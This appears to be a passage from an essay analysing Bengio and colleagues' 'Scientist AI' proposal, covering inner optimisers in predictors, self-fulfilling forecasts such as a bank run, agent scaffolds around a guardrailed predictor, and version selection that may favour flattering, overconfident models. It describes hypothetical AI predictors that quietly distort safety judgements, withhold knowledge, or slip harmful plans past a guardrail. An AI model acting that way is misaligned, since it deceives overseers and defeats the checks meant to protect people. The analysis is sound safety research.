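A network trained only to predict might still contain an *inner optimiser*, a process that pursues a goal of its own. Some people expect this because pursuing goals is such a general way to solve problems. In a forum discussion, *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one participant objects that the arguments for this view start with an agent already trapped in a box and told to predict, whereas developers make predictors by fitting them to past observations. Another replies that the model that best predicts the data would probably pursue goals anyway. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) offers a more hopeful view of prediction, arguing that it is a simpler objective than most.

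Bengio and colleagues don't rule out inner optimisers, but they argue that a harmful one would have to distort many safety judgements while keeping them consistent with everything else the predictor says, and that training penalises each distortion. The Explainer also has to put its reasons into words that people can check. A goal that never appears in words could escape this check, and the researchers accept that they have only partly solved how to get an AI to report everything it knows. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that a partial solution is enough for safety, because such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

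This reply is convincing for a goal that appears by chance, but less so if the features that make a network good at predicting also make it good at pursuing goals. Dangerous predictors could then be rare among random networks but common among accurate ones, and the claim that R_shell is small at every level of loss would be false. The argument needs evidence about accurate networks, which nobody can find by drawing settings at random.

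### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose a bank's customers stay calm if the published chance of a run is 30 per cent or less, and the real chance is then 10 per cent. If the published figure is higher, they panic and the real chance rises to 99 per cent. Forecasts of 10 per cent and 99 per cent would both be accurate. But the outcome is much more certain after the second, so its average squared error is about 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the first. If developers rewarded forecasts for their accuracy after publication, they would be training the predictor to cause a panic.

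The Scientist AI's training never uses that result as a reward. The predictor instead learns to answer hypothetical questions, such as how likely a run would be if the published figure were 10 per cent. The scaffold searches for figures that would remain correct once published. If it finds several, it follows a written rule to choose one, such as taking the figure with the least predicted harm. Here it would publish 10 per cent.

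This moves the choice from the network's settings into code that people can read. But the method works only if the predictor answers the hypothetical questions accurately, and Fornasiere and colleagues say ensuring this is still an open problem. Most of those questions concern forecasts that nobody publishes, so there is no result to check the answers against.

### Agents built around the predictor

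A developer could easily turn the predictor into part of an agent. A scaffold could list possible commands, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to fix a bug, and run the likeliest. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, the whole system would probably be an agent, since it would choose other commands if their effects changed. For Butlin it would be more like a route planner, because a programmer supplied the goal and the system learned only to predict what commands would do.

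Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent. To address the worry that passive systems can't compete, they let the scaffold search, run code and use other tools. The scaffold's goals are then visible, and the guardrail can check each action. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, reports that Bengio wants to use the predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' agents, and believes it could later become a capable agent without losing its guarantees.

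The safety bound doesn't support that belief, because it doesn't cover such agents. Searching for the best action can also select harmful plans that the guardrail wrongly approved. Suppose there are 10,000 harmful ways to finish a job, and the guardrail wrongly approves one in a thousand. Ten harmful plans will pass, and if harmful plans tend to be effective, the scaffold may well choose one of them. A stricter threshold would help, but it would also block more of the useful plans. A forum critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, objects more broadly that the proposal doesn't adequately address what would follow if it succeeded, and predicts the same failures as with agents.

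### Choosing between released versions

Even if no part of training depends on the consequences of a model's outputs, selecting among versions after release could reintroduce that dependence, as it could for the coding model. A company might keep the version customers like best, which could be the one that sounds more certain than the evidence allows.

Bengio and colleagues forbid developers from choosing between versions of a predictor by what happened after release, including how accurate each version proved. Developers may use only measures that they can calculate from the fixed training data. They may still record what happened after release as ordinary evidence for training a later predictor. That predictor can then learn that customers panicked after a forecast, but developers may not keep a version because its forecasts calmed customers.

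Within a single training run, a company could follow this rule fairly easily by fixing its measures in advance and keeping sales figures away from the people who choose. Between releases, it would be harder, because managers see which products make money and engineers hear complaints about the version that withholds too many answers. The rule also doesn't cover competition between companies. If firms with more flattering predictors drive the others out of business, the market will have selected for flattery even though every firm complied.

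The danger of a lapse depends on how rare dangerous predictors are. Choosing one of four versions can make a dangerous result at most four times as likely. If a company does this every month and builds each new set from the version it chose the month before, a year of choices can multiply the risk by at most 4^12, or about 17 million. That increase would be harmless if the share of dangerous predictors were anywhere near 10^−20,000. If the share were one in a billion, the risk could rise to nearly 2 per cent.

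The rule is strangest when a predictor has done harm. If one of two released versions contributed to a disaster, the rule would forbid the company to withdraw it and build on the other, as almost anyone would want. That would also be selection by consequences, which Bengio and colleagues exclude even when the aim is to avoid harm. The company could instead withdraw both versions, tighten the guardrail, and train a new predictor from scratch on data that include a record of the disaster. That would be expensive, and its engineers would have to accept the new predictor's predictions without adjusting it until customers were happy.
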